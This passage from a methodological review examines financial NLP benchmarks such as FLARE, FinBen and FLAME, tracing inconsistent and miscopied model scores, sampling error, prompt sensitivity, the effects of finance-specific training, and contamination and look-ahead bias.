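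RoBERTa scored 66.3 with only 236 sentences labelled by people, but it had first been trained on about 13,000 sentences labelled by Gemma, so its score depended partly on the general model. A lead of two points on 418 sentences could also be due to chance. The best result, 70.2, came from a system that combined both models with data on interest rates, inflation and other market conditions in the months before each statement.

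### Newer models on the same datasets

FLAME, from June 2025, is the broadest update. Matlin and colleagues tested its 23 models only zero-shot, partly because of cost. Running DeepSeek-R1 cost about $260, compared with $4 for Llama 3.1 8B. The next table compares FLAME's best scores with GPT-4's from 2023. The GPT-4 scores are all zero-shot. Those for FOMC and FiNER-ORD come from Xie and colleagues, and the others come from Li and colleagues.

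| Dataset | GPT-4 in 2023 | Best score in FLAME | Best model in FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPB | 0.83 | 0.94 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Headlines | 0.84 | 0.86 | Gemma 2 9B |
| FinQA | 0.69 | 0.84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| ConvFinQA | 0.76 | 0.85 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| FOMC | 0.71 | 0.67 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| FiNER-ORD | 0.77 | 0.81 | DeepSeek-R1 |

The largest gain is on FinQA, where GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 all score within a point of Claude. Some of the gain reflects more generous scoring, since FLAME used a language model to judge whether answers matched. Reasoning before answering may also have helped, as GPT-4 itself had reached 0.78 in 2023 when Li and colleagues made it write out its steps.

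The apparent gain on FPB may come mostly from which sentences were tested. GPT-4o scored 0.93 in FLAME, but in tests by Vamvourellis and Mehta it scored 0.90 on the sentences whose labels all annotators agreed on and 0.73 or less on the rest. This suggests that FLAME used the unanimous sentences or a similar set. GPT-4 had already scored 0.96 on the unanimous sentences in 2023.

Some of FLAME's lower scores also need caution. On ConvFinQA, 19 of the 23 models scored 0.42 or less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.40 on it and 0.84 on FinQA, although the two datasets use the same kind of report and calculation. Matlin and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that models do poorly at step-by-step deductions. A problem with the prompt or with extracting the answers seems at least as likely, because GPT-4 had scored 0.76 on ConvFinQA two years earlier.

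Matlin and colleagues say that gaps in earlier evaluation methods led to "an erroneous belief in a far lower bound" of what language models can do in finance. They may well be right, because many of the zeros in FLARE and FinBen came from formats. But FLAME's results don't establish this, because its models are mostly newer than those in the earlier benchmarks. Showing that the old methods underestimated models would require running the same models under both methods. FLAME also leaves out finance-tuned models, so it does not update the comparison between FinMA and GPT-4. On two other financial tests, *FinReasoning* (2026) and *RealFin* (2026), finance-tuned models scored below general ones.

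Models trained on FPB's labels still scored higher on it than other models in results from 2026. Bisharat and Hean (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, tested models on the 2,264 sentences whose labels all annotators agreed on. Claude Opus 4.5 got 93.6% right and Qwen 2.5, a general model with only 3 billion parameters, got 92.1%. Two models fine-tuned on FPB scored above 99%, which Bisharat and Hean attribute partly to overlap between the training and test sentences.

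*Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) reports that FinGPT, the finance-tuned model that scored zero on FPB in FinBen, reached an accuracy of 0.92 on the full dataset, including contested sentences. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, general models small enough to run on a single graphics processor, scored 0.80, only three points below GPT-4's zero-shot score in 2023.

*BizCompass* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score far out of line with these: 99.4% on FPB for GPT-5 with worked examples in the prompt. The annotators themselves matched the answer key on at most 88% of all the sentences, so a model is very unlikely to score this high on the full dataset without having seen the labels. GPT-5 may have been tested only on sentences where the annotators all agreed, or its training data may have included the labelled sentences.

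GPT-5 showed no similar improvement in predicting share prices. Hao and colleagues report that it scored 57.4% on CIKM18, almost the same as GPT-4 in 2023 and no better than always predicting a rise would score on FLARE's version of the test.

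## Why one model gets different scores on one dataset

The PIXIU and FinBen papers report an entity F1 of 0.83 for GPT-4 on the loan agreements in FLARE's NER dataset. Later, the researchers who measured that score published scores of 0.57 and 0.36 for a model of the same name on sentences from the same agreements. Other scores in the two papers have also changed between publications, and some of these changes are due more to the test than to the model.

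### GPT-4 on the loan agreements

Li and colleagues published the score of 0.83 in May 2023, in the first version of their paper. Xie and colleagues copied it into the PIXIU preprint a month later and kept it in the NeurIPS version. Li and colleagues replaced the score when they revised their paper in October 2023. FinBen still has the old number, although its first preprint, *The FinBen* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2024), dates from 20 February 2024 and its revision from 19 June.

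| Version of the paper by Li and colleagues | Worked examples | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, entity F1 | 20 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| May 2023, macro F1 | Few-shot | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| October 2023 | 20 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| October 2023 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Xie and colleagues describe GPT-4's score as 5-shot in the PIXIU paper, and the comparison in the previous section used that description. But Li and colleagues, who ran the test, used twenty examples rather than five.

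Only the difference between the last two rows has a well-documented cause. Twenty worked examples raised GPT-4's score by 21 points, although Li and colleagues also changed the wording of the prompt slightly. Their zero-shot prompt told the model to identify person, organisation and location entities, but didn't explain how to list them or whether a word like "Bank" counts as a name.

The fall from 0.83 to 0.57 is harder to explain, because both tests used twenty examples. In May, Li and colleagues dropped test sentences that contained no names, and they do not mention doing so in October. A model can't gain anything from such a sentence, but every name it lists there is wrong, so leaving these sentences out can only help. The possible effect follows from another way of writing F1:

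F1 = 2 × correct names / (names listed by the model + names in the key)

If the number of correct names stays the same, the denominator of F1 has to grow by about 46% for the score to fall from 0.83 to 0.57. If the model originally listed about as many names as the answer key contains, it would have to add almost that many false ones. This could happen in a loan agreement if the model took every "Borrower" and "Lender" for an organisation, but the filter alone seems unlikely to explain such a large drop.

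Both models lost about 26 points between May and October. A change in the test or the scoring would explain this better than a change in the models, since updates would be unlikely to lower both scores by the same amount. The October version describes the metric as entity-level F1 in the text but as macro F1 in the list of datasets, so the scoring is unclear.

The old score of 0.83 gives GPT-4 the best NER result in FinBen, where Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 excels at extracting information. With a score of 0.57, GPT-4 would rank behind FinMA, which scored 0.69.

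### GPT-4 on FinQA

GPT-4 has three scores on FinQA. Li and colleagues reported 62.87% in May 2023. In October they reported 68.79% zero-shot and 78.03% when the model wrote out its reasoning. PIXIU and FinBen both use the May score, rounded to 0.63.

ChatGPT's score instead fell between the two versions, from 58% to 49%. More lenient scoring would probably have raised both models' scores, so it is unlikely to be the main cause. The models themselves may have changed. Li and colleagues used the model versions available on 30 April 2023 for the first paper and those available on 7 July for the second. These dates are documented, but the effect of an update is an inference. A new prompt could also have helped one model and hurt the other. Both models' ConvFinQA scores stayed the same, most likely because nobody reran that test.

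The gain from written-out reasoning is better documented, since both October scores come from the same paper. But Li and colleagues also changed the answer format, using a software feature that made the model return its reasoning and its final number in separate fields. A scoring program can extract a separate number more reliably than one at the end of a paragraph, so the format change may account for part of the nine-point gain.

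The October paper also contains two apparent errors. Li and colleagues state in the text that written-out reasoning raised ChatGPT's score by 10 points and GPT-4's by 15, but their table shows gains of 15 for ChatGPT and 9 for GPT-4.

The other slip affects the comparison in the previous section. The October table gives FinQANet, the small fine-tuned model, 68.90% on FinQA and 61.24% on ConvFinQA, while the May version has the two numbers reversed. The May order is correct for FinQA, because Chen and colleagues, who built both the dataset and the model, reported 61.24% there. FinQANet's scores in the previous section should therefore be 0.61 on FinQA and 0.69 on ConvFinQA. FinMA is still far behind on both, but GPT-4's zero-shot score on FinQA, which had seemed equal to FinQANet's, is more than seven points higher. GPT-4's lead on ConvFinQA shrinks from 15 points to under 8.

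### Three scores for FinMA-7B

FinMA-7B's F1 on FPB is 0.86 in the PIXIU preprint, 0.94 in the NeurIPS version and 0.88 in FinBen. The preprint and the NeurIPS version give the same number of epochs, the same learning rate and the same 48,450 FPB examples. Its other scores changed too, and not always for the better:

| Dataset and metric | FinMA-7B | FinMA-7B-full | FinMA-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPB (F1) | 0.86 → 0.94 | 0.87 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.88 |
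| FiQA-SA (F1) | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.79 → 0.82 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| NER (entity F1) | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.69 → 0.64 | 0.62 → 0.62 |
| ConvFinQA (exact match) | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.40 → 0.40 |
| ACL18 (accuracy) | 0.50 → 0.49 | 0.56 → 0.51 | 0.49 → 0.49 |
| CIKM18 (accuracy) | 0.56 → 0.43 | 0.53 → 0.50 | 0.43 → 0.43 |

FinMA-30B has identical scores in the two versions on all nine datasets they share. If a new FPB test set had caused the jump to 0.94, the larger model's score should have changed at least slightly. Xie and colleagues most likely retrained the smaller models and carried over the old results for the larger one, though this is an inference, since they do not mention retraining. If that is right, the NeurIPS table compares a new 7B model with an old 30B one, and the smaller model's six-point lead on FPB shows little about the effect of size.

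A smaller training set may explain the fall in the NER score. FIT had 1,366 source sentences for this dataset in the preprint but 609 in the NeurIPS version. The validation and test sets stayed about the same size, so the training set shrank from about 1,165 sentences to about 408.

The NeurIPS version keeps some claims from the preprint that its new scores don't support. In both versions, Xie and colleagues write that FinMA-7B-full did significantly better than GPT-4 on ACL18, one of the share price datasets. The preprint's scores fit this claim, with 0.56 for FinMA-7B-full and 0.52 for GPT-4, but in the NeurIPS version FinMA-7B-full has 0.51 and GPT-4 still has 0.52. Both versions also say that FinMA-7B beats BloombergGPT on NER, although its score dropped from 0.75 in the preprint to 0.59 in the NeurIPS version, just below BloombergGPT's 0.61.

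The 0.88 in FinBen is probably the score of a different model, FinMA-7B-full. FinBen's "FinMA 7B" has the same scores as the preprint's FinMA-7B-full on FiQA-SA, NER, Headlines, FinQA and ConvFinQA, and is within a point of it on FPB. Its share price scores match those of FinMA-7B-full in the NeurIPS version. FinBen also describes its model as trained on both language and forecasting tasks, which is true of FinMA-7B-full but not of PIXIU's FinMA-7B.

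### Scores that seem to be in the wrong place

FinBen marks scores copied from earlier papers with an asterisk. On FinQA, GPT-4's 0.63 has an asterisk and Gemini's 0.00 does not, so a reader would assume that Xie and colleagues tested Gemini themselves and that it got nothing right. Even if that is true, comparing the two scores would be unfair, because GPT-4's comes from Li and colleagues, who used their own prompt and scoring.

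Gemini's zero may not be a test result at all. Here are the first eight columns for the two question-answering datasets in the NeurIPS version of PIXIU and the FinBen preprint, in their original order:

| Model in PIXIU | FinQA | ConvFinQA | Model in FinBen | FinQA | ConvFinQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.58 | 0.60 | ChatGPT | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.76 | GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
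| BloombergGPT | – | 0.43 | Gemini | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.00 | 0.00 | LLaMA2 7B-chat | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FinMA-7B | 0.06 | 0.25 | LLaMA2 70B | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| FinMA-7B-trade | 0.00 | 0.00 | ChatGLM3 6B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FinMA-7B-full | 0.04 | 0.20 | FinMA 7B | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| FinMA-30B | 0.11 | 0.40 | FinGPT | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first seven pairs of scores are the same, except that a zero has replaced the dash for BloombergGPT's FinQA score, which was never published. Several models could easily score zero on both datasets, but it would be a strange coincidence for Gemini to match BloombergGPT's 0.43 and for LLaMA2 70B to match both of FinMA-7B's scores. Someone probably reused the old table and changed the model names without replacing all the numbers.

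Xie and colleagues cite the results on these two datasets as evidence that Gemini and LLaMA2 70B have limited numerical reasoning. But on TAT-QA, a similar dataset, Gemini scores 0.18 and GPT-4 scores 0.13, so the large gap on FinQA does not appear there.

The repeated credit scores are a clearer error. FinBen gives GPT-4 the same F1 of 0.55 and MCC of -0.02 on eight datasets covering credit, fraud, bankruptcy and insurance claims. It gives ChatGPT 0.20 and -0.10 on the same eight. PIXIU reports both pairs as results for German credit, the only one of the eight datasets it includes, so they are most likely German credit scores and wrong for the other seven. FinBen also repeats a pair for LLaMA2 70B, 0.17 and 0.00, which is FinMA-7B's German credit result in PIXIU. The version of FinBen published at NeurIPS still contains the repeated pairs.

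### How large a difference can be due to chance

Even a correctly copied score depends on which questions happened to be in the test. For accuracy, the standard error measures this uncertainty:

standard error = √[*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*]

Here *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of independent test items. About 95% of the time, the score on a random sample is within 1.96 standard errors of the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

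For a score of 0.80 on FiQA-SA's 235 items, the standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 235) = 0.026, so the margin is about 5 points either way. For 0.78 on FPB's 970 items, the margin is 2.6 points. These margins are only approximate for F1 because it is not a simple proportion.

If two models answered separate sets of questions, the difference between their scores has a larger margin of error than either score. If they answered the same questions, the margin depends on how often only one of them was right. Suppose model A gets 12 more of the 235 items right than model B, a lead of 5.1 points. If A alone is right on 22 items and B alone on 10, the margin on the difference is 4.7 points, so the lead is probably real. If A alone is right on 42 and B alone on 30, the lead is the same but the margin is 7 points. Readers can't calculate this margin from the two overall scores, which is a good reason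 to publish the results for each item.

The preprint's 9,700 FPB test items are 970 sentences, each tested with ten instructions, so they don't shrink the margin of error as much as 9,700 different sentences would. FiQA-SA went from 2,350 items in the preprint to 235 in the NeurIPS version because the preprint also counted each of its texts ten times.

Putting 9,700 into the formula for a score of 0.78 gives a margin of 0.8 points, which is far too small. A model that misreads a sentence under one instruction will usually misread it under the others, so the ten answers are not independent. If *r* is the correlation between answers to the same sentence, the ten prompts are worth about this many independent items:

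effective items = 9,700 / (1 + 9*r*)

Assuming a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is about 1,180 items and the margin is 2.4 points. Asking every question ten times would therefore reduce the margin by only 0.2 points.

Xie and colleagues averaged three runs for the results they produced themselves in the NeurIPS version of PIXIU. Averaging reduces the effect of randomness in the model's replies, but every run uses the same 970 sentences.

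Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain most of the revisions above. PIXIU and the October paper by Li and colleagues use the same 1,147 FinQA test questions. The margin of error for a score of 0.63 on those questions is 2.8 points, less than half of GPT-4's gain. FinMA-7B-full's five-point drop on ACL18 also exceeds the margin of error, which is 1.6 points for a score near 0.50 on 3,720 items.

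### How much the prompt matters

Li and colleagues ran ChatGPT ten times for each number of worked examples. Scores varied even when the number stayed the same, so they concluded that the model is quite sensitive to which examples it gets. The number of examples it needed also depended on the task. About six were enough for sentiment, but the loan agreements required more than fifteen.

When researchers put six questions about a gold headline into one prompt, performance dropped noticeably on three of them: whether the headline was about the past, whether it was about the future, and whether it compared gold with another asset. FLARE asks about each tag separately, so its Headlines scores are not directly comparable with scores from a test that asks all the questions at once.

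Instructions may matter even more in calculation questions. In the 2025 audit of CodeFinQA by Tang and colleagues, the corrected questions and answers do not explain at least 9 points of one model's gain and 12 points of the other's. The most likely source of those points is the new instructions about answer format, but Tang and colleagues did not test the instructions separately, so this is only an estimate of their effect.

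The PIXIU preprint could have measured directly how much sentiment scores vary with the instruction, because it paired every FPB sentence with all ten instructions, but it reports only the overall score. Separate scores for each instruction would have shown whether FinMA's 0.86 was typical or an average of very different results. FinMA had trained on all ten instructions, though, so scores would probably have varied more for a model that had never seen them.

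A good zero-shot test would give each model several differently worded instructions with the same meaning and report the range of scores as well as the average. If one model scores between 0.74 and 0.82 depending on the wording, another model's score of 0.80 with a single prompt is no evidence that the second model is better.

### What a paper needs to report

To make a score reproducible, researchers need to publish:

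- the exact version of the model and the date of the test
- the full prompt, including any worked examples, their order and how the researchers chose them
- the settings for generating replies, such as the length limit and whether the model had to write out its reasoning
- the test items that remained after filtering, with the number of different texts and the number of prompts for each
- the scoring program, or the instructions to human readers, with the rules for rounding and unreadable replies
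- the number of runs and how much the scores varied between them
- for a copied score, the version of the source paper and the conditions of the original test

The model's raw replies are also worth publishing, because other researchers could then score them with a different program and check whether a zero came from wrong answers, unreadable answers or an empty cell in a table. Once a company withdraws an old version of a model, outsiders can't repeat the test, so the saved replies may be the only way to check the score.

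## Whether finance training improves the same starting model

Comparing FinMA with GPT-4 can't isolate the effect of finance training, because the two models also differ in size, original training and general instruction tuning.

A better test compares the same model before and after finance training, using the same prompts and scoring on datasets that were not used in training. Ideally, it also includes a second copy trained on material unrelated to finance, because almost any further training can help a model that follows instructions badly.

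Vicuna-7B, the version of LLaMA tuned on conversations, is the closest thing to such a second copy for FinMA-7B. It wrote better news summaries than FinMA, but we would need LLaMA's own summarization score to tell whether FinMA lost an ability that LLaMA had.

### More pre-training on financial text

In the simplest kind of finance training, the model continues to train on next-token prediction, but with financial text and without labels or answers from the benchmark.

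Xie, Aggarwal and Ahmad (2023), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training for Building Domain Specific Large Language Models*, did this with two sizes of Pythia, an open general model. They collected 23.9 billion tokens of financial news and company filings, about 8% of the amount in Pythia's original training. On one cloud machine, the training took 3 days for the smaller model and 18 for the larger. They tested both models before and after on four FLARE datasets, with five worked examples in each prompt, so these results are 5-shot. The scores are F1 out of 100:

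| Dataset | Pythia 1B, before → after | Pythia 6.9B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| FPB | 43.9 → 46.5 | 55.8 → 64.4 |
| FiQA-SA | 56.3 → 44.5 | 61.3 → 53.0 |
| Headlines | 44.7 → 53.0 | 43.8 → 54.1 |
| NER | 49.2 → 55.5 | 41.6 → 48.4 |
| Published average | 48.5 → 49.9 | 50.6 → 54.8 |

(The paper prints the first score as 4.394, but its average is only correct with 43.94.)

Both models improved on three datasets but lost 8 to 12 points on FiQA-SA, although it tests sentiment, like FPB. The paper reports an average relative gain of 8.3% for the larger model, or about four points.

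Even that may overstate how certain the result is, because scores depended heavily on which examples were in the prompt. Xie, Aggarwal and Ahmad ran the smaller model ten times with different random choices. Its average rose from 53.1 to 55.1, but the standard deviation between runs was 7.5 points before the training and 2.5 after. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference is

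√(7.5² / 10 + 2.5² / 10) = 2.5 points

so a gain of 2.0 could easily be due to chance. None of the changes on the four separate datasets reaches two standard errors either.

The choice of text may matter more than the amount. Training on 0.24 million tokens of unlabelled text from the four tasks raised the average to 57.1, more than the whole financial collection did. Training on a tenth of the collection, chosen for its similarity to the task texts, raised it to 59.8. These averages are noisy too, but they suggest that scores rise most when the training text resembles the test, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the model has become better at finance.

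FLARE may also miss part of what the training achieved. Before the finance training, the larger Pythia model wrongly described Cathie Wood as the founder of an organic marketing company. Afterward, it correctly identified her as an investor and the founder of Ark Investment Management. FLARE's prompts include the document each question is about, so this kind of knowledge rarely affects the score.

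The smaller model's average on four general tests fell from 28.4% to 27.6%. Most of the drop was on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday description. The model's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, had little room to fall because it started at 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

### Adding labelled examples

Rodriguez Inserte, Nakhlé and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Adaptation for Financial Sentiment Analysis*, compared training on documents with training on labelled instructions. They used two small general models, Pythia-1.4B and Meta's OPT-1.3B. The instructions came from PIXIU's training data, with one wording per text instead of ten. An extended set added artificial examples made with LLaMA 2. In each cell, the first F1 is Pythia's and the second is OPT's:

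| Training | FPB | FiQA-SA | Headlines | NER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.29 / 0.48 | 0.16 / 0.29 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Documents | 0.41 / 0.13 | 0.16 / 0.58 | 0.57 / 0.39 | 0.30 / 0.00 |
| Instructions | 0.82 / 0.84 | 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.59 / 0.53 |
| Extended instructions | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.97 | 0.56 / 0.29 |
| Documents, then extended instructions | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.69 / 0.34 |

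Most of the improvement came from training on the labelled instructions. On the first three datasets, the models could choose only among the permitted labels, so bad formatting can't explain their low starting scores. Training on documents alone raised five scores, lowered two and left one at zero. Adding document training before the extended instructions raised Pythia's NER score by 13 points. With this combination, OPT gained nothing on FPB and lost a point on Headlines, although Rodriguez Inserte and colleagues write that it seems to give a higher score on every task.

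The amount of text used in the document training is unclear. The paper gives 389,000 tokens, over half of them from general sources. That would fill only about 190 of the 2,048-token blocks used in training, yet the researchers saved four versions of each model per pass through the data, so the figure may count blocks instead of tokens.

The model was trained on all four datasets, and the paper lists unseen tasks as still to be tested, but it does show that a model with 1.4 billion parameters can learn FLARE's labels almost as well as FinMA-7B did. Pythia's final score of 0.84 on FPB is 0.02 below FinMA-7B's in the PIXIU preprint.

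### DianJin-R1 and Fin-R1

Newer finance-tuned models write out their reasoning before they answer. Two prominent ones from 2025 are DianJin-R1, from Alibaba Cloud and Soochow University, and Fin-R1, from a team led by Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. Both started from versions of the general model Qwen2.5 that had already been tuned to follow instructions, so their gains are less likely to come from learning to do that.

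The developers trained both models in two stages. In the first, the model imitated worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, after other models had filtered out bad ones. The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer earns one point for the required format and one for being correct. The training then makes an answer more or less likely according to how it compares with the others:

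advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four answers earn 2, 1, 1 and 0 points, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71. The best answer has an advantage of 1.4, the worst has −1.4, and the two in the middle have 0. Up to half of an answer's reward is for using one particular format, which could make the model less flexible when a test requires another.

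Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DianJin-R1*, come closest to the ideal experiment. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on different combinations of three datasets, then tested all the copies on the same five tests. CFLUE contains Chinese financial exam questions. CCC contains customer service conversations in which the agent may have broken compliance rules. MATH-500 and GPQA are general tests of mathematics and science. The table shows accuracy after the first stage, with seen datasets in bold:

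| Trained on | CFLUE | FinQA | CCC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 69.4 | 66.7 | 55.0 | 71.4 | 33.8 |
| CFLUE | **75.1** | 71.7 | 70.5 | 75.1 | 36.0 |
| CFLUE and FinQA | **75.2** | **80.9** | 70.0 | 75.3 | 36.0 |
| CFLUE and CCC | **75.2** | 71.8 | **95.0** | 76.3 | 35.4 |
| All three | **75.5** | **80.3** | **93.0** | 74.9 | 34.9 |

Training on the exam questions alone raised the FinQA score by 5 points, even though the exams are in Chinese and FinQA is in English. Adding FinQA's own examples raised it by another 9 points. On CCC, the exam questions added 15.5 points and CCC's own examples added another 24.5. Transfer from the exam questions therefore accounts for between a third and two-fifths of the total gain on each dataset.

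Some of this transfer may have little to do with finance. The mathematics score also rose by nearly 4 points, so imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions may have helped with calculations of any kind. The same paper also reports results for a general model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to general problems. It scored 95.0 on MATH-500, 14 points above Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but was less than a point better on CFLUE and slightly worse on FinQA and CCC. DianJin-R1-32B, trained on financial material, gained 9 points on CFLUE and almost 40 on CCC, so general reasoning practice alone probably doesn't explain those gains. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek started from a version of Qwen2.5 without instruction tuning, and because DianJin-R1-32B was trained on data from all three financial datasets. DianJin-R1-32B also gained only 1.3 points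 on FinQA, despite training on thousands of its questions.

Reinforcement learning on only Chinese exam questions had mixed effects on the 7B model. Its CFLUE score rose from 75.5 to 80.3, but its FinQA score fell from 80.3 to 77.7. Zhu and colleagues suspect the FinQA score fell because the training was in Chinese and FinQA is in English, though a fall of that size could also be due to chance.

The largest gain, on CCC, is also the hardest for outsiders to check. CCC is not public, and its test set has only 200 conversations, taken from the company's own customer service. Several of the DianJin-R1 developers had also built CFLUE.

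*Fin-R1* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that its model, also called Fin-R1, averaged 75.2 on five financial tests, more than 17 points above other models of its size. The model's 60,091 training examples came largely from existing benchmarks, and training had probably made it familiar with the task in at least one of the five tests. A published training example asks whether a tweet is bearish, bullish or neutral, which is also the task in TFNS, one of the five.

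### Results on unfamiliar tests

In August 2026, a new benchmark tested both models on a task that neither had practised. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, put 4,123 errors into 973 financial documents, mostly Chinese and all published after February 2025. Some errors need only general knowledge to spot, such as the date 31 April. Others involve financial terms or regulations, or need reasoning across the document, as when the text gives growth of 10.9% and a later table gives 5.7%. The model had to quote the faulty sentence and name the type of error. The scores are F1 out of 100:

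| Model | General knowledge | Financial knowledge | Financial reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (starting model) | 14.7 | 8.3 | 3.8 | 9.9 |
| DianJin-R1-7B | 18.7 | 17.2 | 8.7 | 15.8 |
| Fin-R1 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 24.9 | 18.1 | 8.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.6 | 38.6 | 28.0 | 40.0 |

Finance training improved one copy of Qwen2.5 and made the other worse. DianJin-R1-7B improved most at detecting errors of financial knowledge, where one would expect finance training to help. He et al. conclude that fine-tuning on related tasks does not improve error detection, but DianJin-R1-7B's 6-point gain is evidence against such a general claim.

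Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of about the same size, would still be the better choice. It scored 30 points higher than the older Qwen without special finance training. With reasoning switched off, it was barely ahead of DianJin-R1-7B, so most of its lead over that model came from reasoning before it answered. DianJin-R1-7B had also learned to reason, using financial examples, but gained much less from it.

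*BizFinBench.v2* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss for Fin-R1, using questions from users of a financial platform that covers Chinese and US shares. Zero-shot, Fin-R1 averaged 11.5% and its starting model 21.0%. Part of the gap looks like a format problem. On a task about checking whether financial data are accurate, Fin-R1 scored 0.5% zero-shot but 35.7% when the prompt requested step-by-step reasoning. Without that task, Fin-R1's zero-shot average is still clearly lower, at 12.9% against 19.4%. Three of Fin-R1's developers also co-wrote the benchmark paper, so the test is unlikely to be unfair to their model.

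The same benchmark is less informative about DianJin-R1-32B because its starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was not tested. DianJin-R1-32B scored 35.7%, against 41.3% for Qwen3-32B, a newer general model of the same size. It did well against models of its own generation, matching Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has more than twice as many parameters, and beating DeepSeek's general reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B by 4 points. Finance training may well have helped DianJin-R1-32B, but not enough to make up for its older starting model.

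*FinReasoning* also lacks the starting model, but it separates three kinds of work. The scores are out of 100:

| Model | Finding and correcting errors | Working with a database | Open-ended analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.7 | 63.2 | 57.9 |
| Fin-R1 | 22.8 | 48.2 | 73.7 |
| DianJin-R1-7B | 20.7 | 30.9 | 70.8 |

Much of the weakness on database tasks comes from format failures. On the hardest of these tasks, Fin-R1 gave a usable answer 60% of the time and DianJin-R1-7B only 16%. Fin-R1's usable answers were right 61% of the time, close to GPT-5's 63%, although the questions it answered may have been easier.

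The finance-tuned models' lead in open-ended analysis is more surprising, because both also beat Qwen3-235B, a far larger general model, which scored 67.6. They may write better financial analysis, but a style shared with DeepSeek's models could also have raised their scores. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reference answers and was one of the two models that judged the replies, and both finance-tuned models had learned from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company. Blind ratings by financial analysts would help settle the question.

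### When finance training pays off

Finance training works best on a narrow task with plenty of labelled examples. He et al. trained Qwen3-14B to find errors in financial documents, using examples made in the same way as their test. Its F1 rose from 43.2 to 53.9. GPT-4o, the best model they tested without such training, scored 48.3. Its scores on five other kinds of financial task changed by about 2 points at most, some up and some down. The training would be useful to a firm that only needs to find such errors, but it did not make the model better at finance in general.

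Training can also let a small model nearly match a larger system with much less computation. On CCC, a system built from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reached 95% accuracy by checking each compliance condition separately, which took an average of 8.15 model calls per conversation. DianJin-R1-7B reached 94.5% with one call. Counting only parameters and calls, that is roughly 84 times less computation, though the length of the replies would change the figure. Fewer calls should also mean a faster answer. However, DianJin-R1-7B was trained on reasoning that the larger system had produced, and producing it took a lot of computation.

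Small models do especially well on material that resembles their training. In *RealFin*, Fin-R1 correctly answered 84% of English questions from the Chartered Financial Analyst exam, close to the score of XuanYuan3-70B, a finance-tuned model with ten times as many parameters.

A firm can keep its data private by running a model on its own computers, and Rodriguez Inserte and colleagues note that smaller organisations can do this with models of this size. Privacy is a good reason to choose a small open model, but not necessarily a finance-tuned one, because a bank can also host a general-purpose model such as Qwen3-8B.

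Du Xiaoman, a Chinese internet finance company, claims broader gains for XuanYuan 4.0, which it built from ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B-Base. In *Financial Intelligence and Reasoning Evaluation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare it with ByteDance's own instruction-tuned version of Seed-OSS-36B. The comparison is useful because the two models have the same size and origin but differ in their later training. However, XuanYuan 4.0's training included mathematics and science as well as finance.

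XuanYuan 4.0 averaged 92.2% on questions from professional exams, against 87.6% for ByteDance's version. On 3,000 questions about practical work in finance, it scored 79.1, against 76.3 for ByteDance's version and 77.5 for GPT-5.2. It scored lower than ByteDance's version in four of the eight sectors (insurance, securities, fund management and trusts), although Zhang and colleagues write that it "consistently outperforms" that model on these questions. Its largest gain, 8.5 points, was in financial technology, which is Du Xiaoman's business.

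Du Xiaoman also built the test with two universities and trained the model that scores the 2,000 open-ended questions. Part of XuanYuan 4.0's training used scenarios from the company's internal business, which may resemble the test questions. The gain may still be real, but a lead of less than 3 points under these conditions is weak evidence. The other two finance-tuned models in the test, DianJin-R1 and an earlier XuanYuan model, scored about 65 on the practical questions, below every general model. A stronger test would compare XuanYuan 4.0 with ByteDance's version on a benchmark that neither company was involved in.

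## Test questions and market outcomes in the training data

A model can score too high even on a benchmark built by outsiders if its training data contained the answers. Contamination means that the training data included test items or near copies of them. Look-ahead bias occurs when the model has to predict a past event but its training data included reports of the outcome. In one FLARE item, for example, the model has to predict whether Boeing's share price would rise on 2 November 2020. A copy of that item in the training data would be contamination, while a market report about Boeing's gains that day would cause look-ahead bias.

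Even a small leak of either kind can raise a model's score. A model that could answer 80% of the questions without having seen them, and that remembers the answers to a random 20% of the whole test, will score 84%.

### Which answers the models could have seen

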